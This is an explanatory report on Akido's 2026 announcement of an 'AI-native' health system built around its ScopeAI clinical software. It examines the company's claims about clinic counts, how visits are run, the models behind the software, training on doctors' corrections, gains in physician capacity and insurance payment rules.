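# Akido's "AI-native" health system and its ScopeAI software

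## What did Akido announce in July 2026, and is it the first of its kind?

Akido is a Los Angeles company that runs medical clinics and develops artificial intelligence (AI) software for them. The software, ScopeAI, suggests questions for clinic staff to ask during a visit and then drafts the likely diagnoses, a treatment plan and a note, which a doctor approves, changes or rejects. On 30 July 2026 Akido (2026) announced that it "is building" the first "AI-native" health system in the United States. This means extending ScopeAI to 100 clinics, to virtual care (remote appointments) and to field medicine, which includes street medicine (treating homeless people where they live). Akido works in California, New York City and Rhode Island.

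Akido made several smaller changes alongside the announcement. In Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself 'First AI-Native Health System' in U.S* (2026), David Raths explains that the company dropped "Labs" from its name because it considers itself past the research stage. It also renamed its clinics from Akido Care to Akido Medical. Matt Rothstein, who had helped build the Apple Card platform at Goldman Sachs, became vice president of engineering. Cambron Carter, who had co-founded the dental AI company Pearl and co-led its applications to the Food and Drug Administration, became principal AI architect. Akido already had an AI ethics council, and it added an AI Clinical Advisory Council, which it describes as independent, made up of clinicians, insurance executives, patient advocates and health equity specialists.

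ScopeAI is a set of large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation or write a document. Many American doctors already use a simpler kind of AI called an ambient scribe, which transcribes a visit and writes the note while the doctor asks the questions. In the kind of visit Akido has promoted since 2025, a medical assistant sits with the patient and the software supplies the questions. Medical assistants have limited clinical training and may not diagnose or prescribe, so the doctor checks the results of the interview instead of conducting it.

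### What the wording commits Akido to

Akido's headline, "Akido Announces the First AI-Native Health System in the US", reads as though the system already exists, but Akido says below it that the company is building the system. Trade reporters disagreed about whether it was finished. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* says the company has "announced plans to build" such a system. Fierce Healthcare wrote in its *Weekly Rundown* for the last week of July that Akido "works to become" the first, and it put the deployment in the future. Jasmine Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, described the system as finished and already operating across the 100 clinics.

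Akido was already describing itself as AI-native months before it announced, on 30 July, that it was building an AI-native health system. In January 2026, Akido Labs (2026) presented new executives under a headline about the growth of "its AI-Native Health System", and a job advertisement that Akido Labs (2026) posted on 21 July called the company "the first AI-native care provider". The wording of publicity material is weak evidence, but what Akido announced was a wider deployment of software it already had, largely in clinics it already had. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a new kind of institution opened that day.

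The figure of 1 million patients also needs care, because outlets described it differently. Healthcare Innovation has the fullest wording, "access to a population of 1 million patients". Fierce Healthcare shortened this to "reaching one million patients". Pennic described Akido as "serving 1 million patients" in a summary, but as providing access to care for "1 million covered lives" in the text on the same page. In insurance, a covered life is a person enrolled in a health plan, whether or not they ever see a doctor.

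In January, by contrast, Akido Labs reported "serving over 500,000 patients", and the job advertisement of 21 July still gave the figure as 500,000 or more. A medical network would not double in nine days, so most likely one figure covers patients of the network and the other covers everyone whose insurance would let them use it. This is a guess, and Akido does not appear to have published an explanation. Neither figure is the number of people who have had a visit with ScopeAI.

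### From data exchange to clinics

Akido started out in a different business. Around its founding in 2015, USC Viterbi Magazine's *Akido Practices MMA* described it as a platform for exchanging data among hospital record systems, home blood-pressure monitors and outside developers' apps. It came out of a joint programme of the medical and engineering schools at the University of Southern California (USC), whose hospitals were to be its first users. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, paid $120,000 for 7% of the company, valuing it at about $1.7 million. Joshua Lee, then chief information officer of the medical school, imagined an app on the platform that would compare a patient's symptoms, vital signs and medicines with the medical literature to help the doctor make a diagnosis. ScopeAI has a similar purpose, but Akido then planned only to supply the platform for other developers' apps in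 hospitals it did not run. Prashant Samant, a co-founder and now chief executive, compared it to an app store.

For some years, Akido's customers were mostly public bodies and non-profits, including the Los Angeles health department, the cities of Long Beach and Santa Monica, and the federal Food and Drug Administration. In September 2022, Akido Labs (2022) announced its own medical network, through what it called a partnership with Chaparral Medical Group, a multispecialty practice in the Pomona Valley, east of Los Angeles. HIStalk Practice's *News 9/12/22* (2022) reported the deal as an acquisition. Chaparral's founder, Prasad Jeereddi, continued to run the medical side and became Akido's chief medical officer.

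At that time, Akido's reason for owning clinics was prevention. It proposed to use patients' social and economic circumstances to predict who was likely to develop chronic illness, and to intervene early. This plan did not require an AI that could interview patients, and the release does not mention one.

In December 2023, Rhode Island Primary Care Physicians Corporation (2023), a group of more than 150 doctors and other practitioners with over 200,000 patients, announced a joint venture with Akido. A new board was to have three Akido representatives and two physicians. The deal nearly doubled Akido's patient base, to just under half a million, and accounts for most of the company's growth on paper between 2022 and 2026. Again, the announcement discussed prediction and prevention but did not mention ScopeAI.

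By May 2025 Akido had changed its pitch. Akido Labs' *Akido Raises $60 Million Series B to Expand Reach of ScopeAI* presents ScopeAI as the answer to the shortage of doctors. Akido estimates that Americans need over 3 billion doctor visits a year and that the country can supply 825 million. The company also quoted satisfaction scores from AI-led visits, so these were already under way. Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes how Samant and his co-founder Jared Goodner, the chief technology officer, acted out one of these visits at a technology conference that year. Samant played the patient, and Goodner played a helper without clinical training who followed the software's prompts.

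Oak HC/FT, a health care and financial technology investment firm, led the $60 million round. Y Combinator, the investment fund Future Communities Capital, the cancer-treatment group Comprehensive Blood & Cancer Center, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, all put in more money. The new investors included SNR and Greco; Jack Greco, a founder of the car-auction company ACV Auctions, later joined Akido's board. Akido had raised more than $100 million in all by early 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*.

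### Which clinics, and how many use ScopeAI?

Put side by side, the public counts look like this.

| Date | Patients | Clinics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | over 250,000 | 36 locations (Chaparral) | Akido Labs; HIStalk Practice |
| December 2023 | just under 500,000, with Rhode Island | no total | Rhode Island Primary Care Physicians Corporation |
| May 2025 | nearly 500,000 | "nearly 100", and 90 further down | Akido Labs |
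| January 2026 | over 500,000 | no total | Akido Labs |
| July 2026 | "access" for 1 million | 100 | Healthcare Innovation |

The network was thus about as large in May 2025 as in July 2026. The news in July was the spread of ScopeAI, but Akido does not appear to have published how many clinics used the software before the announcement or how many have used it since.

Before July 2026, ScopeAI seems to have been used in only some of Akido's specialties. In 2025 Web Summit reported that Akido's Southern California clinics were using it in 45-minute visits that patients could book for the next day. Early in 2026 Fierce Healthcare reported its use in cardiology, endocrinology (hormones and diabetes), pulmonology (lungs), rheumatology (joints and immune disease), primary care and street medicine. Akido counts 26 specialties in its network, so most did not yet have it. In January 2026 LAist carried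 a report that Akido planned to start using the software with homeless patients in the San Francisco Bay Area the following month. Fierce Healthcare also described ScopeAI as improving "alongside over 240 clinicians", but this probably doesn't mean it had 240 regular users. Akido gave 240 as the size of its whole provider network in May 2025, and it is unlikely that every provider was using a tool that had reached only a handful of specialties.

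Akido's "100 clinics" may include independent practices. Chaparral had 36 locations when Akido took it on, and the Rhode Island group has 65 primary care practices, according to Akido's job advertisement *Patient Navigator*. Together that makes 101, but the two figures come from different years and the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, nearly two thirds of the "100 clinics" are Rhode Island practices, which the group itself described as independent in 2023. The provider numbers are consistent with that share, since the group had more than 150 practitioners in 2023 and Akido's entire network had about 240 in 2025.

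This would make the July plan much harder than it sounds. A company can tell staff at its own clinics to change how they conduct visits, but it has to persuade an independent family doctor in Rhode Island, who may have practised for thirty years and be happy with the current arrangement. Three seats on the group's board would help with contracts and shared services, but perhaps less with changing how its doctors see patients.

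It is also unclear whether all 100 clinics will get the same thing. In May 2025 Akido Labs described a visit in which a medical assistant, prompted by the software, interviews the patient, and one provider oversees several assistants. The July accounts describe a smaller change. According to Healthcare Innovation, ScopeAI listens during the visit, organises the clinical picture and gives the physician "a diagnostic head start". Samant said in a statement for the announcement that it takes administrative work off doctors and "supports investigative intake". MedTech Spectrum quotes Jocelyn Dee, a street medicine physician at Akido, on using it herself with patients who have no medical records. A doctor could use such software in an otherwise ordinary appointment, as an ambient scribe that also suggests questions and diagnoses. That would be useful and much easier to spread across 100 clinics,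 but the doctor would still conduct the visit. Akido may intend both versions, and a clinic using either could truthfully be counted as having ScopeAI.

Akido does not seem to have reported on the progress of the expansion between August and early December 2026.

### What "AI-native" could mean

"AI-native" has no agreed or legal definition. By analogy with "digital native", it ought to mean a health system that has had AI at its centre from the beginning, and Akido does not qualify by that definition. Chaparral had been treating patients for more than 40 years when Akido arrived, and the Rhode Island group dates from 1994. Akido is converting existing practices, which is arguably the more valuable goal, since nearly all American medicine takes place in them.

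In July, Matt Siegler, who runs Akido's provider network, gave his own definition of an AI-native health system. Fierce Healthcare quotes him as saying that Akido is one because of a shared commitment to wider access to care and "the discipline to safely use innovative technology like ScopeAI to achieve it". He contrasts this with a "point solution", software for a single task, and with pilot programmes. The contrast is reasonable, but the definition is no help, because any hospital that has an AI contract and intends to widen access safely would meet it.

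A stricter test would be whether software directs the visit. This separates the 2025 version of ScopeAI from an ambient scribe, and it changes how a clinic is staffed, because the person in the room no longer needs to know what to ask. Akido meets the test when its medical assistants work from the software's prompts, but not when a doctor leads the visit and ScopeAI assists.

Another possible criterion is whether the same company develops the AI and runs the clinics. Most health systems buy AI from an outside company and fit it into their routines. Akido does both, so it can change the software and its clinics' routines together, and it takes in the revenue if the combination treats more patients. This arrangement also removes a check, because a hospital that buys software has some reason to test the seller's claims before it pays, while Akido is its own customer. The criterion fits Akido's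 Southern California clinics better than its joint venture in Rhode Island.

Akido Labs wrote in 2025 that it had used 10 million patient cases to create ScopeAI and that it keeps refining the model with feedback from its providers. If doctors' corrections do go back into training, each visit they review can improve later ones, and a software seller without clinics would find that hard to copy. Outsiders can't tell how much this feedback helps. Akido also did not define "case." Ten million cases would be about twenty for every patient in its network, so either a case is something like a single visit or much of the data came from elsewhere.

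By mid-2026 "AI-native" had become a general term of praise for medical software, and other companies used it without meeting any of these conditions. The Fierce Healthcare column that carried the Akido news also applied it to athenaOne, the records and billing software that athenahealth sells to medical practices. *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Fred Pennic, 2026), published a month earlier, covers a product from Abridge, which is best known for its ambient scribe and was expanding from notes to insurance claims and nursing work. Both products are software for other organisations' clinics.

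### Who else could claim to be first?

Akido often uses the word "first" to describe its work. It has called ScopeAI a "first-of-its-kind system" and its New York programme for ride-share drivers a first-of-its-kind programme. A release that Santelog republished describes ScopeAI as "the first AI system capable of running a comprehensive patient visit". Akido's *Physician Lead*, an advertisement on Oak HC/FT's job board, repeats the claim about the first AI-native care provider. "First AI-native health system" is the broadest of these claims, and several organisations have done, or plan to do, parts of what it covers.

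Forward was an earlier example, and it automated more of the visit. The San Francisco company, founded in 2016, ran primary care clinics on software it had written itself. In late 2023 it began to install CarePods, booths in which patients took their own measurements and worked through an automated check-up with no staff beside them. It closed in November 2024. So neither common ownership of clinics and software nor a visit conducted by software was new in 2026. Unlike Forward's CarePods, Akido keeps a person in the room who can reassure a patient, notice that something looks wrong or take a blood pressure properly. Forward also charged its members a fee and did not bill insurance, whereas Akido, as Fierce Healthcare reports, works with commercial insurers and with Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older people and for people with low incomes. That difference makes Forward's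 failure poor evidence about Akido's prospects, though the failure does show that a company can own both its clinics and its software and still close.

K Health, a New York company, partners with hospital systems. Its software interviews patients by text chat, then gives the history and some possible diagnoses to a doctor, who sees the patient remotely. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has offered such visits since 2023. Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital system in Massachusetts, launched its version, Care Connect, in 2025, mainly for people who cannot find a regular doctor. As at Akido, software gathers the history and the doctor decides. Unlike at Akido, patients use the software directly, and the service operates alongside the hospitals' ordinary clinics without changing how they work. Neither hospital system is "AI-native" if the term describes how an entire organisation sees its patients,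 but both qualified before July 2026 if it only requires AI to take the history and propose the diagnosis in routine care. Counsel Health, which pairs AI with physicians in a messaging service, sells a similar arrangement to insurers and health systems.

The University of Texas at Austin has called a hospital it plans to build "AI-native", though Akido is already treating patients. A new hospital fits the term more literally than a network of practices from the 1980s and 1990s, because its planners can arrange wards, records and staffing around the software before the first patient arrives.

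Akido can defend a narrower claim, that it may well be the first American company to run staffed clinics in several specialties, take ordinary insurance and use its own AI to direct visits there. This claim rests on the assistant-led visits in Southern California and the street medicine teams. It would extend to a "health system" across three states only if the clinics in Rhode Island and New York come to work the same way.

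## What happens during a ScopeAI visit?

An assistant-led visit starts with a medical assistant reading a question aloud from a screen. As the patient answers, ScopeAI records and transcribes the conversation and displays new questions for the assistant to read out. A September 2025 article in MIT Technology Review describes this procedure in Akido's clinics, and LAist describes nearly the same one for Akido's street teams. On those teams, an outreach worker with no medical training may hold the tablet or laptop.

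The questions depend on what the patient has just said, unlike those on a paper form. A language model can follow up on remarks that a form doesn't cover, made in ordinary speech and in any order. But nobody can list the questions in advance, and two patients with the same complaint may get different interviews. Public accounts don't specify whether the assistant may skip or add questions.

Akido does not seem to intend this kind of visit for everyone. *The Future of AI-Enabled Healthcare*, a profile of the company by its lead investor, Oak HC/FT, says that the assistant can manage visits "with less complex patients", which leaves doctors more time for hard cases. But it is difficult to tell which patients are less complex before anyone has interviewed them, since a tight chest, for example, may come from a pulled muscle or a failing heart. Some of the sorting happens after the interview,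 when the doctor can ask to see a patient whose case looks complicated on paper, but by then the software has already chosen the questions.

During the interview, ScopeAI builds a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, ranked by likelihood. Doctors do this in their heads. A good next question is one whose answer would change the ranking. For example, if a breathless patient says that lying flat makes it worse, heart failure moves up the list. Akido does not appear to have published how ScopeAI chooses its questions or decides when it has enough answers to stop. Stopping too early could be as harmful as asking the wrong question, because the ranking would be based on an incomplete history.

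Akido demonstrated ScopeAI to CalMatters, the news organisation whose article LAist republished, using the example of an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. After several follow-up questions, ScopeAI suggested chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, lasting lung damage usually caused by smoking) or chronic bronchitis. It proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test called spirometry and an albuterol inhaler. These suggestions are sensible, and spirometry is the right test to confirm COPD. But the two diagnoses overlap so much that they are hardly alternatives, and heart failure can also cause breathlessness at that age. The patient had no real illness, so the demonstration can't show whether the first suggestion was correct.

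### The note and the doctor's check

ScopeAI then drafts a note for the doctor. According to MIT Technology Review, the note contains a summary of the visit, the most likely diagnosis, two or three alternatives and recommended next steps, with a justification for each diagnosis and recommendation. Akido Labs calls these justifications a "justification log".

The reasons make the note quicker to check because a doctor can compare each one with the summary, although the same system also wrote the summary. They are weaker evidence of how the software reached its answer. A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one, and the argument may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis.

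It therefore matters whether the doctor sees anything besides the note. CalMatters, in a newsletter item about its own article, says the doctor "reviews the interaction", which could mean the transcript, the recording or only the note. Reading the transcript of a long interview would take up much of the time the arrangement is supposed to save, so most doctors probably work from the note and look further when something seems wrong. Akido does not appear to have published a rule about this.

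The doctor can sign the plan, change it or arrange to see the patient. In street medicine, the doctor usually reviews the plan the same day, according to LAist, and can do so remotely. Web Summit's page on Akido's 2025 conference talk describes a physician editing the plan in real time, but an AI wrote that page from a transcript, so it is weak evidence that clinics work this way. If the doctor reviews the note while the patient is still in the clinic, someone can ask a missed question in a minute, but after an evening review someone has to phone the patient.

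Fierce Healthcare says that a licensed "provider" reviews and approves every recommendation. That person may not always be a doctor, because in the US "provider" also covers nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose and prescribe but have shorter training.

### A worked example

The patient and ScopeAI's questions and suggestions in this example are fictional, but the steps follow the published descriptions. A 61-year-old man books a visit at a cardiology clinic because his chest has felt tight for three weeks.

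| Stage | Medical assistant | ScopeAI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Measures blood pressure and pulse, then asks what brings him in | Transcribes his answer: tightness across the chest when he climbs stairs | Absent |
| Follow-up | Reads out each new question | Generates questions: how long it lasts, whether it comes on at rest, whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, whether he smokes | Absent |
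| Diagnosis | Stays with the patient | Ranks stable angina first (narrowed arteries that starve the heart of blood during effort), then acid reflux and a strained muscle | Absent |
| Note | Stays with the patient | Drafts a summary and a plan, with reasons: a heart tracing, blood tests, a scan of the heart's arteries, daily aspirin, and nitroglycerin for attacks | Absent |
| Review | Records the heart tracing once the doctor orders it | Nothing further | Reads the note, corrects the plan and signs it |

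Suppose the man says that the tightness comes on when he climbs stairs, "not at rest". Stable angina of this kind usually leaves time for tests over the following days or weeks. If the tightness has started to come on at rest, it can be the first sign of a heart attack, and he should go to an emergency department at once. If he had said "now at rest" and the software transcribed "now" as "not", the summary, the ranking and the justifications would all be consistent, and a doctor who read only the note would find nothing odd. The assistant heard the real answer and is best placed to catch the mistake, provided that the transcript is on the screen and checking it is part of the job.

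A question that nobody asks is harder to notice. For example, nitroglycerin and sildenafil (Viagra) both widen the blood vessels, and taking them together can lower a man's blood pressure dangerously. He may not mention sildenafil unless someone asks, and if he bought it online it won't be in his records. The doctor would then have to notice that the note doesn't mention it. ScopeAI might well include this question, because pharmacology textbooks warn about the combination. Facts about how a patient lives are less predictable. Brett Feldman, who directs USC's street medicine programme, told CalMatters about a patient with scabies for whom the usual medicated wash was useless because he had nowhere to shower.

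The third possible error is missing a problem with a heart valve. A stiff, narrowed aortic valve can cause exactly the same tightness on the stairs as narrowed arteries. A doctor with a stethoscope will often hear it as a murmur, but a microphone on the desk won't pick it up, and medical assistants aren't trained to interpret heart sounds. Nitroglycerin is also riskier for a patient with a badly narrowed valve. The software could still suggest an ultrasound of the heart, but only if it had listed valve disease as a possibility based on the man's answers alone.

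In this example, the doctor is in the building and notices both gaps. She crosses out the nitroglycerin for now, has the assistant ask what else the man takes, and comes in to listen to his chest. She hears a murmur, so she puts valve disease at the top of the list and adds the ultrasound. She keeps the tests of his arteries because the two conditions often occur together, then signs the plan. ScopeAI has saved her most of the interview and all the typing. If she had read the note at home that evening, she could have phoned him, called him back in, or signed the plan as it stood, which would have taken the least effort.

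### What ScopeAI is built from

ScopeAI's language models work in sequence, and each has one task in the visit, according to MIT Technology Review. Most are fine-tuned versions of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, but the system also makes some use of Anthropic's Claude. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one job. For instance, a general model that has already learned English and a good deal of medicine might be trained on thousands of interviews, each paired with the question a good doctor asked next, until the questions it generates resemble the doctors'.

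A company can download a model like Llama and run it on computers it controls, so it doesn't have to send patients' words to an outside supplier, and the model doesn't change until the company changes it. Claude can't be downloaded, so Akido has to send text to a service that runs it. It is not public which tasks Akido gives to Claude or what patient information they involve.

Splitting the work also lets engineers test each step separately and replace one model without rebuilding the rest. But each step uses the previous one's output without checking it. In the example, the model that ranked the diagnoses would have received the word "not", with nothing to indicate that the patient had said "now".

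This build doesn't quite match some of the publicity. In Akido Labs' funding announcement of May 2025, Andrew Adams of Oak HC/FT attributed the company's accuracy to its long-term patient data and "its foundational model". A foundation model is the large general model on which an application is built. According to the September account, most of what ScopeAI is built on came from Meta. Akido's own contribution would be the fine-tuning, the data behind it and the way the steps fit together. That may be the more valuable part for a clinic, but a competitor could start from the same Llama models.

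No description of the models more recent than September 2025 seems to be public. Pennic, covering the July 2026 announcement, calls ScopeAI an "ambient clinical intelligence engine" and names no model. Akido had probably replaced some of the models by then, since developers release better ones every few months. Any test result for ScopeAI therefore applies only to the version tested. A new model could improve the software overall but make it worse at a particular task, such as asking about other medicines.

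### How doctors' corrections train the software

When a doctor changes a draft note, Akido uses the correction to train its software further, according to MIT Technology Review. Akido Labs calls its set-up a "reinforcement-loop-human-feedback (RLHF) environment". The abbreviation normally stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Akido could also use a simpler method and train the model directly to produce the doctor's version. It does not appear to have said which method it uses, or how often a newly trained version reaches the clinics.

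In the example, the model would receive the interview and a corrected list with valve disease at the top. With enough cases like this, it could learn to suggest a heart ultrasound more often for men in their sixties whose chests tighten when they climb stairs. But it could not learn to detect the murmur that the doctor heard through her stethoscope, which led her to correct the list. Unless she recorded the murmur and the training data included it, the data would not show why she had changed the list.

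Approvals are less reliable training data, because a doctor may sign a note after thinking the case through or may sign it hastily after many others that day. If both count as success, the training rewards notes that doctors sign, which are not always correct. Patient outcomes, such as scan results, hospital admissions and repeat visits for the same complaint, would be a better guide. Akido is unusually well placed to collect this information because it runs the clinics and has its own electronic records, but it has not said publicly whether it uses outcomes in training.

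Akido is also unclear about the 10 million "cases" in its original training data. Akido Labs calls them "patient case studies" and Fierce Healthcare calls them "real patient cases", which could be quite different. A case study in medicine is usually a written account of one patient, often an unusual one, that doctors publish to teach other doctors, while a patient case could be any entry in a clinic's records. A model trained mainly on published case studies would have had too many examples of rare diseases and too few of common illnesses.

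According to Web Summit's AI-written account, Akido spent six years compiling the cases and finished its research and development in 2023. If that is right, the work began around 2017, some five years before the company had its own clinics, so many of the cases must have come from elsewhere. The same account says ScopeAI compares each patient with the case studies during the visit, whereas Fierce Healthcare says Akido trained the software on them. These are different designs, though Akido may use both. Software that looks up similar cases can show them to the doctor, while a trained model has learned patterns from the cases and can't identify which patients those patterns came from.

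Whatever the cases are, the software probably learned more from them about diagnosis than about interviewing. A finished medical record contains the symptoms the doctor thought worth recording and the doctor's conclusion. It seldom includes the questions the doctor asked, and never the ones the doctor forgot to ask. A model needs conversations to learn what to ask next, and Akido's best source of those is the ScopeAI visits themselves. So ScopeAI's questions may have improved a good deal since the first visits, but they may also have become more like the ones earlier versions asked.

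### Did the doctor's role change, or only the description?

In September 2025 Jared Goodner, Akido's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company was focused on what it could do to "pull the doctor out of the visit", which describes a visit without a doctor. In July 2026, however, Akido said that ScopeAI gives the physician a "diagnostic head start", which suggests that the doctor still has work to do. MedTech Spectrum interprets it that way, writing that the software reduces doctors' administrative and cognitive workloads "during consultations".

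The two phrases are compatible if read literally. A cardiologist who opens a finished note with a ranked list of diagnoses has a head start, even if she never meets the patient. Reducing a doctor's "cognitive" workload also means the software does some of the thinking, which is a larger claim than saying it saves her paperwork.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the assistant-led visit continued. In January and February, LAist and Fierce Healthcare both described an assistant or outreach worker doing the interview and a doctor or other provider approving the result. In July, Healthcare Innovation reported the "head start", but the same article said that community health workers gather the information and send it to the physician's device, where the physician reviews it and orders what the patient needs. At least in street medicine, the old workflow continued under the new wording.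 Pennic's July article also credits ScopeAI with five times more face-to-face time and a satisfaction score of 96. Akido Labs had published both figures in May 2025 for its AI-based visits, so it would need new measurements if it had since redesigned the visit around the doctor.

The wording, however, had begun to soften before July. The highlights of Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), published that February, describe the platform as helping health workers with data collection, documentation and patient engagement. The software was also proposing diagnoses, a much larger role.

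Akido had reasons to change its language even if nothing changed in the clinics. In 2025 it was raising money, and investors like the prospect of needing less of a scarce, expensive worker. By mid-2026 it had to win over the doctors in its own network, and few doctors want to join a company that hopes to remove them from the room. So Samant began the July statement by saying that doctors were leaving medicine because the system asks too much of them, and promised them time for "what only a human doctor can do". Regulators and insurers also tend to prefer software that assists doctors to software that replaces them.

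But the workflow may really have changed in some places. If the newly added clinics use ScopeAI in ordinary doctor-led appointments, "head start" describes them accurately, while "pull the doctor out" still describes the older clinics in Southern California. This seems the most likely explanation, though it is based on how the July accounts describe the software, not on any report from inside a newly converted clinic.

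Akido does not appear to have published, for any period, the share of ScopeAI visits in which a doctor speaks to the patient, though its systems presumably record who was present at each visit. That figure, broken down by clinic for the periods before and after July 2026, would do much to settle the matter.

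## Can one doctor see four or five times as many patients, and who pays?

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported Akido chief executive Prashant Samant's claim that ScopeAI lets doctors see four to five times as many patients as before. Other figures from that year are a little lower. Oak HC/FT, Akido's lead investor, wrote in May that Akido had designed the software to extend specialists' reach three to four times. An AI-written account of Akido's talk at Web Summit gives a fourfold increase in daily capacity. Akido does not appear to have published the number of patients per doctor before or after adopting ScopeAI to support any of these figures. In an assistant-led visit, the doctor may only read the patient's note, so "see" can overstate the doctor's contact with the patient.

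### How large is the shortage?

Akido says Americans need 3 billion doctor visits each year but only 825 million are available, and it presents this extra capacity as the answer to that gap. It gave no source for either number in its funding announcement. Oak HC/FT repeated both and added only that the supply figure reflects "current clinical capacity".

The supply figure of 825 million may come from multiplying a count of doctors by a round number of visits. According to the Web Summit account, Samant said that the United States needs four times its 550,000 doctors, and 825 million is exactly 550,000 times 1,500. Over 220 working days, 1,500 visits a year is about seven a day. That is low for a family doctor, though it may be a fair average if the count includes surgeons and others who spend little time in clinic.

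The 3 billion figure is harder to trace. It comes to about nine visits a year for every American, compared with two and a half for 825 million. In the same talk, Samant imagined equipping 16 million Red Cross aid workers with ScopeAI, which he thought could provide 11 visits a year for everyone in the world. He seems to measure need by the care people would ideally get, which is far more than the appointments they try to book and can't. Nine visits a year may be a sensible ideal for someone with diabetes and heart disease, but workforce planners don't define a shortage that way.

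The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, commissions the best-known projection of the physician shortage. MedTech Spectrum cited its figure of "up to 86,000" physicians by 2036 when covering Akido's July announcement. *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024) projects a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000. To get this range, the forecasters paired each supply scenario with each demand scenario and kept the middle half of the results. They assumed that the number of training posts for new doctors would grow, and warned of much larger shortages if it did not. The AAMC still calls this its most recent projection.

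The AAMC estimated that the United States was short of about 37,100 doctors in 2021, or about 4% of the 854,000 it had. The AAMC considers this conservative because nobody has estimated the shortage in most specialties. Akido's figures imply that American doctors meet little more than a quarter of the need, and that the country would need more than 2 million extra doctors working at their present pace. The AAMC also modeled a scenario closer to Akido's idea of need, in which everyone used care as much as insured white people in the suburbs do. The country would then have needed another 202,800 doctors in 2021, about a tenth of the gap that Akido's figures imply.

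ScopeAI is no less useful under the smaller estimate. If software let every doctor handle 5% more patients, it would cover the AAMC's 2021 gap on paper, so Akido could fall far short of a fourfold increase and still help. It would matter more where the extra capacity went. The AAMC expects a shortage of 20,200 to 40,400 primary care doctors by 2036, but thinks lung medicine and endocrinology may have a surplus. ScopeAI was already in use in both specialties by early 2026. By this measure, Rhode Island's family practices are a better place to expand than another lung clinic.

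### How does the arithmetic work out?

Suppose a doctor has 400 minutes a day for patients and gives 20 patients 20 minutes each. To handle four times as many, or 80, she would have 5 minutes for each case, and for five times as many she would have 4. In that time she has to read the note, check anything doubtful, correct the plan and sign it. This is conceivable for simple cases, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether she could catch mistakes at that speed.

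The number of patients a doctor can handle falls quickly if some still need the doctor in person. If a share *p* of patients need the usual 20 minutes and each of the others needs a review of *t* minutes, the doctor can handle 20 ÷ (20*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)) times as many patients as before.

| Patients who need the doctor for 20 minutes | Patients a day, with 5-minute reviews | Patients a day, with 4-minute reviews |
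|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (4 times) | 100 (5 times) |
| 10% | 62 (3.1 times) | 71 (3.6 times) |
| 20% | 50 (2.5 times) | 56 (2.8 times) |
| 30% | 42 (2.1 times) | 45 (2.3 times) |
| 50% | 32 (1.6 times) | 33 (1.7 times) |

If one patient in five needs to see the doctor in person, a fivefold increase is impossible, because 20 of the 100 patients would take up all 400 minutes and leave no time to review the other 80. A fourfold increase would leave 75 seconds for each review. If ScopeAI's note also shortened in-person visits to 10 minutes, and each review took 5 minutes, the doctor could handle 67 patients, or 3.3 times as many.

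The claim depends mainly on what share of patients need to see the doctor, which Akido does not appear to have published. The nearest public figure comes from Counsel Health's messaging service. The company claims to resolve 96% of medical issues without sending the patient to an in-person appointment, according to Fierce Healthcare. If only 4% of Akido's patients needed to see the doctor, 5-minute reviews would let the doctor handle 3.6 times as many patients. But the share is probably higher for people who book a cardiologist than for people who message a doctor about a rash, because heart patients may well need a physical exam.

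The fourfold figure is most believable in street medicine, where a doctor's ordinary day is inefficient. Akido's Matt Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that sending a doctor from tent to tent is financially unsustainable for most providers. If walking and searching limit a doctor to 8 patients a day, she could handle 32 from a desk while outreach workers do the walking, and still give each patient more than 12 minutes.

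The doctor's time is also only part of the cost. At 45 minutes a visit, 80 visits a day require nine medical assistants, each with a room and working 400 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor costs $300,000 a year and an assistant $60,000, and that both work 220 days. An ordinary doctor with one assistant and 20 patients a day then costs about $82 a visit. A ScopeAI doctor with nine assistants and 80 patients costs about $48 a visit, so seeing four times as many patients cuts the cost per visit by about 42%. If one patient in five needs the doctor, she handles 50 patients with six assistants, at $60 a visit. The ScopeAI figures exclude the cost of the software and the extra rooms.

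None of this applies to the doctor-led visits that Akido seemed to be describing in July 2026. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes on each patient, including 5 writing the note. If the software wrote the whole note, she could see 26 patients in the time she now sees 20. If it also saved her 3 minutes of questions, she could see 33. Akido would have to keep the doctor out of most visits to approach four times as many.

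### Which insurers pay for a review without a conversation?

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Medicaid let doctors approve ScopeAI's plans asynchronously (afterwards, without speaking to the patient), while many other insurers required a conversation. Requiring a conversation greatly reduces the number of patients a doctor can handle. If she spends 5 minutes on each note and another 5 talking to each patient, she can handle 40 patients a day, twice the usual number, even if nobody needs a full visit.

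States run their own Medicaid programmes under federal rules, and "Medicaid" here mostly means Medi-Cal, California's programme. Medi-Cal's telehealth rules cover "store and forward" care, in which someone collects information from the patient and sends it to a practitioner to review later. An assistant-led ScopeAI visit with a remote doctor appears to fit this description. Medi-Cal pays the same rate for such care as for an in-person service, according to *Telehealth Frequently Asked Questions* from DHCS, the state department that runs Medi-Cal.

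The same rules bar practitioners from taking on new Medi-Cal patients through store and forward, except at rural health clinics and federally qualified health centers, which serve areas short of care. Even there, the patient must be physically present at one of the clinic's sites. Rural health clinics must be in rural areas and federally qualified health centers must be public or non-profit, so Akido's clinics around Los Angeles are unlikely to qualify. Akido's doctors there would normally have to meet a new Medi-Cal patient in person or by live video, but could approve later visits without speaking to the patient.

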